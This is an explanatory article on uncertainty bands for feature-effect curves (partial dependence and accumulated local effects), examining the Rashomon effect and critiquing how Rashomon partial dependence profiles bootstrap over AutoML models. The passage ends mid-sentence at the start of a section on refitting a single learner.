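# Uncertainty bands on feature-effect curves: pooling estimates across plausible models

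## Feature-effect curves and why equally good models disagree about them

A feature-effect curve is a graph of how a machine-learning model's average prediction changes as one of its inputs, or features, changes. In a model that predicts bicycle rentals, the features might include temperature and weather. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) or a neural network has no single coefficient for each feature, so analysts plot curves to see how the predictions depend on each feature.

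Two models can predict equally well and still give different curves for the same feature. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods that compute the curve for many plausible models and show the spread, usually as a shaded band around an average line. The meaning of the band depends on which models are included and what the curve is meant to describe.

### Partial dependence curves

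The older of the two common curves is the partial dependence (PD) curve, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced. To find its height at one value of a feature, set the feature to that value in every row of the data, leave everything else alone, run the model on the altered rows and average the predictions:

$$\widehat{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f(v,\, x_{i,\text{other}})$$

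Here $\hat f$ is the fitted model, $v$ the chosen value, $n$ the number of rows and $x_{i,\text{other}}$ the remaining features of row $i$.

Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and rain. It predicts 100 rentals plus 10 per degree on a dry day, and 100 plus 2 per degree on a wet one. The data cover four days.

| Day | Recorded temperature | Weather | Prediction at 10° | Prediction at 25° |
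|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5° | wet | 120 | 150 |
| 2 | 10° | dry | 200 | 350 |
| 3 | 20° | dry | 200 | 350 |
| 4 | 25° | dry | 200 | 350 |
| **Average** | | | **180** | **300** |

The PD curve therefore passes through 180 rentals at 10° and 300 at 25°, a rise of 8 per degree. No day in the data has that slope, since dry days gain 10 rentals per degree and the wet day gains 2.

Averaging can hide much more than this. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) point out that a PD curve is the mean of one curve per row. They simulated 1,000 rows in which the outcome rose by 5 per unit of a feature in about half the rows and fell by 5 in the others, depending on the sign of another feature. The PD curve of a well-fitted model was nearly flat, although the feature mattered in every row. The true curve, which is the same average applied to the real relation,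 is also flat, so even a perfectly accurate band around it would lead a reader to think that the feature does nothing. Friedman had pointed out that this cannot happen when a feature's contribution simply adds to that of the other features, because the PD curve then describes the feature's role in the model completely.

### Accumulated local effects curves

When features depend on each other, a PD curve averages in predictions for combinations that rarely occur, such as the wet day at 25° in the table. Apley (2016) proposed the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* to avoid this problem. An ALE curve measures how predictions change across one short interval of the feature at a time, using only the rows in that interval, so the combinations stay close to the data.

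The calculation cuts the feature's range into intervals with edges $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$. With $n_m$ rows in interval $m$, the height at edge $z_k$ is a running total of average changes:

$$\widetilde{ALE}(z_k) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_m} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } m} \left[\hat f(z_m, x_{i,\text{other}}) - \hat f(z_{m-1}, x_{i,\text{other}})\right]$$

A last step subtracts a constant, so that the curve averages zero over the rows.

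The same four days can be split into two intervals, 5° to 10° and 10° to 25°, with two days in each if the coldest day counts in the lower one. Going from 5° to 10° adds 10 rentals on the wet day and 50 on the dry day, an average of 30. Both days in the upper interval are dry, and going from 10° to 25° adds 150 on each. The running total is therefore 0 at 5°, 30 at 10° and 180 at 25°. Its average over the four days, taking each day at the upper edge of its interval, is 105. Subtracting that average gives the finished curve, with heights of −105, −75 and 75.

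Over the same two stretches, the PD curve rises by 40 and 120, while the ALE curve rises by 30 and 150. Neither curve is wrong. They differ because the PD curve averages over one wet day and three dry ones at every temperature, while the ALE curve uses only the weather observed at each temperature. With 50 grid values, by Apley's count, a PD curve also needs 25 times as many model evaluations as an ALE curve, which matters when a method needs curves for hundreds of models.

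### Same error, different curves

Now for the disagreement itself. Four students took two practice tests and then a final exam.

| Student | Practice test 1 | Practice test 2 | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Model A predicts that the final mark will equal the mark on practice test 1. Model B predicts that it will equal the mark on practice test 2. Each is off by 5 marks for the two middle students and exact for the other two, so the models are equally accurate, with a mean squared error of (25 + 25)/4 = 12.5. Yet the PD curve for practice test 1 rises from 10 to 40 under model A and is flat at 25 under model B, because changing the first mark never changes B's prediction. The ALE curves also disagree, since every local change under B is zero. The two practice marks rise together, and four students are too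 few to determine how much weight each test should get.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this situation the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. His main example is a linear regression that may use any five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 such equations, and often many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. In three of these near-ties that Breiman wrote out, variable 8 has a coefficient of −0.6 in one, −13.2 in another, and is absent from the third. The PD curve of a linear equation is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient, so the curve for variable 8 would decline gently in the first case, decline 22 times as steeply in the second, and be flat in the third.

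He found the same thing in more flexible models. Training a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights gave 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Removing a random 2–3% of the training rows was enough to produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the frequency of near-ties between models to noise in the outcomes. Noise makes measured error more variable, which leads complex models to do worse on new data. Analysts then turn to simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of the candidates perform about equally well. If this explanation is right, near-ties should be common in problems like predicting illness or reoffending, and less common where the inputs almost completely determine the outcome.

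To work with the effect one needs a rule for which models count. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ whose error exceeds that of a reference model by no more than a tolerance ε:

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon \}$$

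The reference is often the best model found. Fisher and colleagues distinguish two versions, one that uses expected error over the whole population and one that uses error on the data at hand. An analyst can compute only the second.

The students' marks can illustrate a small Rashomon set. Let the model class contain every weighted average of the two practice marks, with weight $w$ between 0 and 1 on the first. The mean squared error is $50(w - 0.5)^2$, so the best model weights the tests equally and, in this simplified example, has no error. A tolerance ε of 2 admits weights from 0.3 to 0.7. At a first practice mark of 40, the PD curves of those models range from 29.5 to 35.5. Raising the tolerance to 12.5 admits every weight, including those of models A and B, and widens the range to 25 to 40. The band is now two and a half times as wide on the same data because the analyst chose a different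 ε.

### What a curve is meant to describe

*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical researcher with a heart disease dataset of 918 rows. Her random forest predicts slightly better than logistic regression, with a Brier score (the mean squared error of predicted probabilities) of 0.125 against 0.130. She keeps the forest and plots predicted risk against age, using a variant of the PD curve that pairs each age with typical values of the other features at that age. Predicted risk rises with age, with a small bump around 55.

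The bump could belong to any of three things:

- **The fitted model.** This particular forest predicts slightly higher risk around 55. Apart from the averaging over rows, the curve shows this exactly.
- **The learner's average result.** A learner is a training procedure that turns a dataset into a model. If the researcher could draw many new samples of patients, grow a forest on each and average the curves, the bump might survive or it might wash out.
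- **The real relation in the data.** This is the true curve, which comes from applying the same definition to the actual average outcome for each combination of features. Outside simulations nobody knows it.

Someone checking whether a bank's credit model penalizes older applicants needs only the fitted model's curve, while a medical researcher wants the true curve. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) call these purposes model audit and scientific inference, and complain that research on interpretation methods often conflates them. Friedman had already cautioned that a model's curves are informative about the underlying relation only to the extent that the model reflects it, at least qualitatively.

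Agreement among many models shows that an effect is not a quirk of a single model, but concluding that the effect belongs to the phenomenon itself takes a further assumption. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) computes PD curves across a Rashomon set and treats consistent curves as strong evidence for that conclusion. Fisher and colleagues state a version of the assumption in their study of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Their range of variable importance contains COMPAS's own reliance on race only if the class they searched includes at least one accurate model that relies on race to the same degree. For curves, the parallel requirement is that some model in the set has a curve close to the true one. Low prediction error alone does not guarantee that, as the students' marks show.

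### Where the error comes from

An estimated curve can miss the true curve for several reasons, and they respond to different remedies.

One source of variation is the finite number of rows in the average. The bicycle model's PD curve rises by 8 per degree because one day in four was wet. With two wet days in four, the same model's curve would rise by 6. This is estimation variance, and more rows reduce it.

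Another source of disagreement is the training sample. Retraining on new data, or just with a new random seed, gives a new model with a different curve. Such a model is called a refit, and the variation in the curve between refits is called model variance. Breiman's unstable trees are an example of this variance.

The curve also depends on the choice of model. The heart researcher could have defended logistic regression, which was only 0.005 behind the forest, but she would never have seen the logistic regression's curve by refitting the forest.

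The last is bias that the candidates share. Suppose the true relation is U-shaped and symmetric, and every candidate is a straight line. With plenty of data, all the lines will be nearly flat, so they will agree closely but be wrong. The gap between the average curve over all refits and the true curve is model bias. Adding refits of the same learner does not reduce this bias, and a band based on their spread does not account for it.

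*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) mathematically separates bias and the two kinds of variance for both PD and ALE curves. It also identifies another possible bias, from averaging over the same rows that trained the model. The paper analyses one learner at a time, so its decomposition does not cover the choice between learners, which is where Rashomon methods start.

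### Confidence intervals and coverage

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value 95% of the time if it were repeated on new samples. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from Portuguese schools, where each extra mark in Portuguese is associated with 0.77 extra marks in mathematics (95% interval 0.63 to 0.91). The 95% is the procedure's success rate over repeated samples, not the probability that this particular interval contains the true slope. It holds only if the procedure's assumptions do, including, in this case, that the relation is a straight line.

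Statistical coverage is how often the intervals from a procedure contain the true value over repeated samples. Researchers measure it by simulation, where the true value is known. They specify a relation, generate a dataset from it, compute the interval, check whether it contains the true value, and repeat. Molnar and colleagues did this 10,000 times for each of their settings. However, they checked the intervals against the learner's average curve rather than the true curve, so a heavily biased learner's intervals could reach the intended 95% coverage in their test and still miss the true curve nearly every time.

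A range across a Rashomon set comes with no coverage figure. In the students' example, the interval from 29.5 to 35.5 came from setting ε to 2, not from repeated sampling, so only a separate test could show how often intervals built this way cover the true value.

### Pointwise and simultaneous bands

Analysts compute a curve at a grid of feature values, put an interval at each one and join the intervals into a band. In a pointwise 95% band, each interval contains the true value at its own grid point in 95% of repeated samples. A simultaneous 95% band meets a stricter requirement, because it must contain the entire curve in 95% of repeated samples. If the errors at 20 grid points were independent, the chance that all 20 pointwise intervals contain the true curve would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

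Errors at neighbouring points are not independent, though. The PD heights at 20° and 21° come from the same fitted model and the same rows, with one feature moved by one degree, so whatever raises one height usually raises the other. ALE heights also share errors because each includes all the changes added up before it. The practice-test models are an extreme case. Every PD curve is a straight line that pivots around 25, and the weight $w$ alone determines the error at every mark. Twenty pointwise intervals for such a line would all be right or all be wrong, so the band would cover the whole line 95% of the time. For most real curves, the chance that the band covers the whole curve is between 36% and 95%.

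How far whole-curve coverage falls below 95% depends on the case. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) reports figures for a different kind of curve, the response over time to a treatment that an experimenter switches on and off. Up to a horizon of eight periods, intervals with close to 95% coverage at each point contained the full curve only about 62–69% of the time. Widening all the intervals by the same factor, from the usual 1.96 standard errors to roughly 2.75, raised whole-curve coverage to about 95%.

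One way to find that factor is the Bonferroni method, which splits the permitted 5% of misses equally among the points. For 20 points, this requires 99.75% intervals, which extend about 3.02 standard errors to each side and make the band about one and a half times as wide as the pointwise band. Unlike Bonferroni, the sup-t method accounts for the correlation between neighbouring points, by estimating how large the biggest standardised error along the curve tends to be. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) notes that sup-t bands are narrower than Bonferroni bands in large samples.

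The extra width is a drawback for anyone who needs only one value. A doctor who wants the average predicted risk at age 60 can use the pointwise interval at that age. But identifying the bump at 55 requires comparing the curve there with the curve on both sides, and a pointwise band gives no 95% guarantee for several ages at once.

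## Averaging curves over near-best models: the Rashomon partial dependence profile

Automated machine learning (AutoML) programs train many kinds of model on one dataset, rank them by error and recommend the best one. Most users then ignore the rest. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek, 2025) proposed keeping every model whose error is close to the lowest, averaging their PD curves and drawing a band around the average. The result is called the Rashomon partial dependence profile. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek, 2026) extended the method from numerical to yes-or-no outcomes and tested it on artificial data, where the true curve is known.

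Both papers call the band a confidence interval. It is an interval for the average curve of the selected models, so it is usually much narrower than the range of curves those models produce. It also narrows as more models are added to the set, even if the models disagree as much as before.

### How to compute the profile

The analyst first runs an AutoML program on a training set. Cavus and colleagues use H2O AutoML, which trains random forests, linear models, neural networks and gradient boosting models (sequences of small trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it), and then builds combinations of them. Each model $M_k$ gets an error score $\phi(M_k)$ on separate test data. For numerical outcomes the score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is roughly the size of a typical miss in the units of the outcome. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is at most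 5% above that of the best model $M^*$:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{M_k : \phi(M_k) \le 1.05 \times \phi(M^*)\}$$

The tolerance ε is therefore a proportion here, unlike the fixed amount in the example of the students' marks. For yes-or-no outcomes, the score is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model qualifies if its AUC is within 5% of the highest.

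The next step is to compute a PD curve for each of the $N$ models in the set, on the same grid of feature values, and average the curves:

$$\bar f(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \widehat{PD}_k(v)$$

Every model counts equally in this average, whether it won or only just qualified.

The band comes from the bootstrap, a method for estimating how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample. The usual version treats the data as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it with replacement (Hesterberg, 2014, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*). Cavus and colleagues resample models instead of rows. They pick $N$ models at random from the set, allowing repeats, average their curves, and do this many times. The band is pointwise, running at each grid value from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these averages.

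Suppose five models of bicycle rentals qualify, and their PD curves at 25° are at 280, 290, 300, 310 and 340. The average is 304. One draw might contain the first model twice, the second once and the fourth twice, for an average of 294. Over all possible draws, the middle 95% of the averages run from 288 to 324, which is the band at 25°. The curves at 280 and 340 lie outside it.

Resampling the models takes little computation because it only re-averages curve heights that the analyst already has. With 10,000 rows, 20 grid values and 12 models, the PD curves for one feature take 2.4 million predictions, and the bootstrap adds none. The procedure never retrains the models that AutoML produced, so its band leaves out how the curves would change with different training rows. Cavus and colleagues (2026) state that resampling models is meant to capture uncertainty from choosing a model, not from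 the data.

### Interval width and the best-model coverage rate

The papers summarise each band with two numbers. The mean width of the intervals, over the $m$ values in the grid, is

$$\text{mean width} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\left[\text{upper}(v_\ell) - \text{lower}(v_\ell)\right]$$

The best-model coverage rate is the share of grid values at which the winner's PD curve lies inside the band:

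$$\text{coverage rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\widehat{PD}_{M^*}(v_\ell) \in \text{band}(v_\ell)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the best of the five bicycle models is the one at 340, the grid value 25° counts as a miss. Each feature has its own width and coverage rate, and the tables report their averages over the features of a dataset.

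The band's width is in the units of the outcome, so comparing it between datasets can mislead. In the 2025 results, the mean width is 5.90 for forest_fires (the area that fires burned) and 0.60 for energy_efficiency (the heating needs of buildings). But the best forest-fire model has an RMSE of 112.5, so the band is about 5% as wide as the model's typical error. The best energy model has an RMSE of 0.71, so its band is 85% as wide as its typical error.

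Unlike statistical coverage, the coverage rate has no natural target. Nothing in the algorithm makes 95% the right figure for the winner's curve, which is itself one of the averaged curves. Cavus and colleagues take a low rate as a sign that the winner's curve does not represent the near-best models well.

### Tests with a known curve

Cavus and colleagues (2026) generated their artificial datasets, of 10,000 rows each, from three formulas. The first combines straight-line terms with a square, a logarithm and a product of two features. The second relies more on products, and adds a sine and a square. The third mixes an exponential, a sine and a power with a categorical feature that adds 3 to the outcome in one of its three categories. Each formula has a random noise term with a variance of 1, 4 or 9, which gives nine settings. They ran each setting with both a numerical outcome and a yes-or-no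 outcome.

Each H2O AutoML run was limited to six minutes and 20 models, not counting combinations, and produced 17 or 18 models. The Rashomon set contained 10 to 14 of these models for numerical outcomes and 15 to 18 for yes-or-no outcomes. The study then measured the mean absolute distance to the true PD curve for both the winning model's curve and the average curve.

| Formula | Noise variance | Numerical: winner | Numerical: average | Yes-or-no: winner | Yes-or-no: average |
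|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.218 | 0.105 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.189 | 0.130 | 0.045 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.232 | 0.150 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.262 | 0.160 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.368 | 0.214 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.347 | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.052 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.216 | 0.171 | 0.083 | 0.072 |

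The average curve is closer to the truth in all 18 comparisons. For numerical outcomes, it reduces the distance by about a third overall, with reductions ranging from 2% to 52%. For yes-or-no outcomes, it reduces the distance by about 17% overall, but hardly at all with the first formula. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired measurements, gives p = 0.0039 for each type of outcome. This is the smallest value possible with nine pairs, and it somewhat overstates the evidence because the nine settings come from only three formulas.

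The paper's conclusion emphasizes the gain under heavy noise, which the table supports only in part. With numerical outcomes, the gap between the two distances grows with noise for the third formula, but for the first formula it is largest at the lowest noise. With yes-or-no outcomes, the average gap shrinks slightly as noise rises. The paper also reports Kruskal–Wallis tests comparing noise levels across 16 combinations of time limit and model limit. The differences were significant for both types of outcome (p = 0.021 and 0.024), but these tests do not by themselves show the direction of the differences.

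More models also qualify when there is more noise, in line with Rudin's explanation of near-ties. In the first formula, a model that matched the true relation exactly would still have an RMSE of 1 at the lowest noise level and 3 at the highest, because no model can predict the noise. The 5% rule admits models whose squared error beyond what the noise causes is up to 17% larger than the best model's at low noise, and up to 72% larger at high noise. The number of qualifying models rises from 10 to 12 of the 18.

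It makes sense that averaging should help. Write $h_k$ for the height of model $k$'s curve at one grid value, $\bar h$ for the average height and $t$ for the true height. Then

$$(\bar h - t)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}(h_k - t)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}(h_k - \bar h)^2$$

The squared error of the average curve equals the average squared error of the individual curves, minus their squared spread. If the true height for the five bicycle models is 300, the individual squared errors average 440 and the squared spread is 424, so the average curve has a squared error of 16 and misses by 4. The average curve therefore always does at least as well as the individual curves do on average. It may not beat the PD curve of the model with the lowest prediction error, since that curve may be unusually accurate too, but the tests are evidence that it usually isn't.

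However, averaging does not cancel errors that all the models share. If the true height were 360, the average of the same five models would be 56 too low, and the band would still run from 288 to 324.

The tests measure how far the average curve is from the true curve, but not how often the band contains the true curve. This could have been counted, since both the bands and the true curves were available. The paper doesn't give the widths of the bands in these tests either, so even a rough estimate isn't possible. The evidence therefore supports the average as a better single estimate than the winner's curve, but doesn't show whether the band deserves the label "95%".

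### Results on real datasets

The 2025 paper applied the method to 35 regression datasets from the public benchmark OpenML-CTR23, with the same limits of 20 models and six minutes. In six datasets, only the winner met the 5% rule, so there was nothing to average. In 15 of the other 29, the band covered less than 70% of the winner's curve. Cavus and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on a single model.

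They also looked for a way to predict where the warning applies. The Rashomon ratio, the share of trained models that qualify, ranges from 9% in the cars dataset to 95% in forest_fires. Across the 29 datasets, its rank correlation with the coverage rate is −0.53 (95% interval −0.75 to −0.19, p = 0.003). They suggest that a high ratio means more diverse models and therefore more diverse curves, so the best model's curve is less likely to represent the rest. If so, a high ratio is a reason to be wary of the best model's curve even before plotting it.

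The 2026 paper repeats the regression benchmark and adds 29 classification datasets, where Rashomon ratios are much higher. In 11 of the 29, every trained model is in the Rashomon set, and no set contains fewer than nine models. One reason is that a poor model can't fall as far behind the best one on AUC as it can in regression. In the numerai28.6 dataset, the best model has an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, and all 13 models are in the set. Coverage rates average 0.32 for the classification datasets, against 0.69 for the regression datasets in the same paper.

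The 2025 regression table is the better source for results on a particular dataset, because the 2026 table attaches many dataset names to different rows and the 2025 labels are more plausible. In 2025, forest_fires has 21 qualifying models out of 22 and a coverage rate of 0.14. In 2026, it has two qualifying models out of three and a rate of 1.00, while the old forest-fire numbers appear, nearly unchanged, beside the name of a dataset on student grades. The best model of Californian house prices has an RMSE of 45,532 in the 2025 table and 3.58 in the 2026 table, which is implausibly small for prices in dollars. Averages over the whole table do not depend on the labels, so the 2026 rows are still usable for that.

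### What resampling the models measures

Neither paper contains the calculations that follow. They use only the published algorithm and the published tables.

The bootstrap estimates how variable a statistic is. Here the statistic is the average height of $N$ curves at one grid value. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of those $N$ heights around their average. Hesterberg gives the standard deviation of a resampled mean, which in this notation is $s/\sqrt{N}$. A 95% interval therefore extends to about

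$$\bar f(v) \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

(Textbooks usually define $s$ with a divisor of $N-1$ in place of $N$, which makes it slightly larger. The bootstrap interval is then narrower than the textbook one by a factor of $\sqrt{(N-1)/N}$.)

The numerator measures disagreement between models, but the denominator does not, and it narrows the band as models are added. If three models have heights of 280, 300 and 320, the band runs from 280 to 320. If the AutoML program had instead trained four near-copies of each, with the same heights, the range and standard deviation would not change, but the band would run only from about 290 to 310, and eight of the 12 models would lie outside it. A reader who took the band's width as a measure of disagreement would conclude that the models in the larger set disagree half as much.

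When a set has only two or three models, the band covers the full range of their curves. Two models give four equally likely draws, one of which contains the lower model twice. That 25% chance exceeds 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile is the lower curve, and by the same reasoning the 97.5th percentile is the upper curve. With three models, the chance of drawing the lowest one three times is 1/27, or 3.7%, which still exceeds 2.5%. With four, the chance of drawing the lowest one every time falls to 1/256, and the endpoints move inwards. The winner's curve is one of those in the set, so with two or three models its coverage rate must be 100%, however much the models disagree. The published rates for sets of this size run from 0.96 to 1. Rounding and a limited number of random draws probably account for the small shortfalls.

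For larger sets, the share of models inside the band depends on how their heights are distributed. If the heights follow a bell curve around the average, the shares are as follows.

| Models in the set | Distance from average to edge of band | Share of models inside |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 s | 67% |
| 9 | 0.65 s | 49% |
| 20 | 0.44 s | 34% |
| 100 | 0.20 s | 16% |

A perfect bell curve describes four models only crudely, and the first figure is nearer 57% if the heights are random draws from such a curve. The difference is about four percentage points with nine models and about one with 20. Either way, a typical winner's expected coverage rate falls as the set grows, to about half with nine models and about a third with 20. Most sets should therefore give a rate below 70%, which does not on its own suggest that the winner is unusual.

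Multiplying the width by $\sqrt{N}$ converts it back into a measure of disagreement, roughly the width of a band that would hold 95% of the individual curves. For forest_fires, with 21 models, the published mean width of 5.9 becomes about 27. Reporting the full range avoids this step.

The narrow band is too narrow in small sets even if the selected models are treated as a sample from all the near-best models that AutoML could have produced, and the band as a confidence interval for the average of that larger population. Hesterberg's figures for normally distributed data imply that a nominal 95% percentile interval contains the population mean about 85% of the time with five observations, 90% with ten and 93% with 20. With two or three models, coverage is lower still, because the interval cannot extend beyond the sampled values. Two independent draws from a symmetric population fall on opposite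 sides of its mean only half the time, and three draws surround it 75% of the time. The interval therefore does worst as a 95% interval in the same sets where the winner's coverage rate is 100%. More bootstrap draws do not fix this, since they come from the same two or three models.

### Checking the arithmetic against the published tables

The 2026 tables list the size of each set, so readers can compare the published coverage rates with those expected for a typical member. In the regression table, 32 of the 35 rows have a coverage rate. They average 0.69, although the paper's conclusion gives 71.6%. Eleven of the 32 come from sets of two or three models, where the rate is close to 1 by construction. The other 21 average 0.52.

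| Outcome | Models in the set | Datasets | Average published rate | Expected for a typical member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 2–3 | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Numerical | 4–6 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Numerical | 7–9 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Numerical | 12–21 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Yes-or-no | 9–22 | 29 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Across the 21 larger regression sets, set size alone predicts an average of 0.53, or about 0.48 with the correction for small sets, and the published average of 0.52 is close to both. Set size also accounts for much of the difference between the two benchmarks. The classification sets average 15 models and the larger regression sets between eight and nine, so the classification rates should be lower even if the models in both benchmarks disagree equally.

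The expected rates match the published ones less well in the details. Among the larger regression sets, the expected rate falls from 0.62 to 0.39 as the sets grow, but the published rate stays around a half. Individual datasets also vary widely. In the 2025 table, forest_fires has a rate of 0.14, where a typical member of a 21-model set would have about 0.33, and health_insurance has 0.78, against about 0.37 for a typical member of a 17-model set. The best forest-fire model therefore seems to be an outlier among its competitors, while the best health-insurance model sits nearer the middle than most. A coverage rate becomes useful when the reader compares it with the rate for a typical member of a set of that size, but neither paper makes this comparison.

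Set size also affects the correlation of −0.53. Eight of the 29 datasets in the 2025 paper have sets of two or three models. All eight have coverage rates above 0.96, and seven have Rashomon ratios below 14%, because two or three models is a small share of about 20. Without these eight datasets, the rank correlation is about −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 21 points. The claim that a high Rashomon ratio is a sign of an unrepresentative winner therefore depends heavily on sets in which the winner could not have fallen outside the band.

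Cavus and colleagues (2026) raised the maximum number of AutoML models from 20 to 40, 80 and 160, with time limits from six to 48 minutes. The maximum had no significant effect on the Rashomon ratio (p = 0.20 for regression and 0.22 for classification), but it did affect the coverage rate (p = 0.019 and 0.015) and the mean width (p < $10^{-8}$ for both). This pattern is expected if the width depends on $\sqrt{N}$, because the Rashomon set grows in proportion to the collection when the same share of models qualifies. Eight times as many models would then narrow the band by a factor of about 2.8, even if the models disagreed just as much. The paper reports that the widths differ, but not by how much or in which direction, so this narrowing remains a prediction. An analyst could check it by running AutoML on one dataset with two different limits.

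The time limit has a similar effect. In the 2025 benchmark, six minutes was enough to train 22 models on small datasets, but only six on sarcos, three on video_transcoding and two on wave_energy. *H2O AutoML*, the software's documentation, states that runs with a time limit can train different numbers of models if the available computing resources differ. Two analysts with the same data and settings could therefore publish bands of different widths because one has a faster computer.

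### Why AutoML models are not independent draws

The formula $s/\sqrt{N}$ describes the error of an average only when the averaged items are independent draws from some population. Survey rows can meet that condition if people were sampled at random, but the models in an AutoML run are far from meeting it.

Most of the list is fixed in advance. According to the documentation, H2O AutoML first trains three gradient boosting models with preset configurations from the XGBoost library, five more from H2O's own version, a random forest with default settings, a close relative of the random forest, a near-default neural network and a linear model. It then searches at random for more boosting models and neural networks, over ranges of settings that its developers chose. The list is not a random sample from any population of models. All the models also learn from the same training rows, so a chance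 pattern in those rows can push many curves in the same direction.

The qualifying models also tend to come from the same family. The documentation includes a sample ranking of 22 models for a physics dataset, in which the best AUC is 0.790. Of the 15 models within 5% of that score, 13 are gradient boosting models and two are combinations of models. The random forest, a related model, all the neural networks and the linear model fall outside that range. A Rashomon profile from this run would count each of the 13 boosting models fully, while other families would contribute only through the two combinations. Its band would mostly show how much gradient boosting varies with its settings.

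Combinations of models, which H2O calls stacked ensembles, add a more direct form of dependence. One type combines all the individual models, and another combines the best model from each family. For numerical outcomes, a stacked ensemble predicts with a weighted sum of its members' predictions, using nonnegative weights. Averaging over rows preserves weighted sums, so the ensemble's PD curve is the same weighted sum of its members' PD curves, apart from a constant. The ensemble's curve adds no new information about the feature's effect, yet the bootstrap treats it as another independent observation. Many datasets in the benchmark have 22 models because the limit of 20 excludes the ensembles.

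Stacked ensembles often win, and they take the top two places in the sample ranking. When the winner is a blend with fairly even weights, its curve will lie near the middle of the set, so the coverage rate will be high largely regardless of how well the models agree. This may be why some large sets have higher rates than expected for their size, though the tables do not show which model won.

Climate scientists have faced the same problem for longer, because they average projections from models that different institutes built with similar methods. In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) tested how much averaging reduces error by comparing simulations of the present climate with observed temperatures. If the models' errors were independent, the error of the average would fall towards zero as models were added. Instead, it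 fell noticeably for about the first five models and barely changed after ten. With 22 models, it was two to three times what it would have been with independent errors. Knutti and colleagues estimated that half of the typical error would remain even with infinitely many models of the same quality.

Suppose that at one grid value each model's error has a standard deviation of 10 rentals, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. With nine models, the curve heights vary with a standard deviation of about 7, and the band extends about 4.4 rentals to each side of the average. But the error of the average has a standard deviation of about 7.5, because averaging does not cancel the error that the models share. The nominal 95% band would therefore contain the true height a little over 40% of the time. With 20 models, the band shrinks to 3.0 rentals on each side while the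 standard deviation of the average's error barely changes, so coverage drops to about 32%. The band becomes a worse interval for the true curve as AutoML trains more models. The correlation of 0.5 is only illustrative, since nobody has measured it for PD curves from AutoML.

According to Knutti and colleagues, people disagree about how to draw such bands because they want to estimate different things. Some statistical methods assume that every model equals the truth plus its own random error, so the uncertainty is about a single central value and shrinks as models are added. Others treat each model as one possible version of the truth, so the uncertainty is about as wide as the range of the models and does not shrink. The Rashomon profile is motivated by the second view, since both papers present near-best models as competing explanations, but its band follows the first.

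*Model Explainability*, another part of H2O's documentation, describes a function that plots the PD curves of all the models from a run on one graph, and another that shows how strongly the models' predictions correlate. With the first, users could see whether the winning model's curve is unusual without any resampling. The second would show whether 15 qualifying models make 15 distinct sets of predictions or something closer to two or three.

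## Refitting one learner many times

A Rashomon profile compares different models trained on the same rows. In a 2021 preprint, revised and published in 2023, Molnar and colleagues vary the rows instead. They train one learner repeatedly on different parts of a dataset, average the PD curves of the refits and put a confidence interval around the average at each grid value. They use the average to estimate the true curve, just as statisticians use a regression coefficient to estimate a real slope.

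### One fixed model or many refits

A PD curve can have a band even when there is only one model. Each height is an average over rows, and an average over a limited number of rows has a standard error. For a fixed model and $n$ rows, Molnar and colleagues estimate the variance of the height at $v$ as

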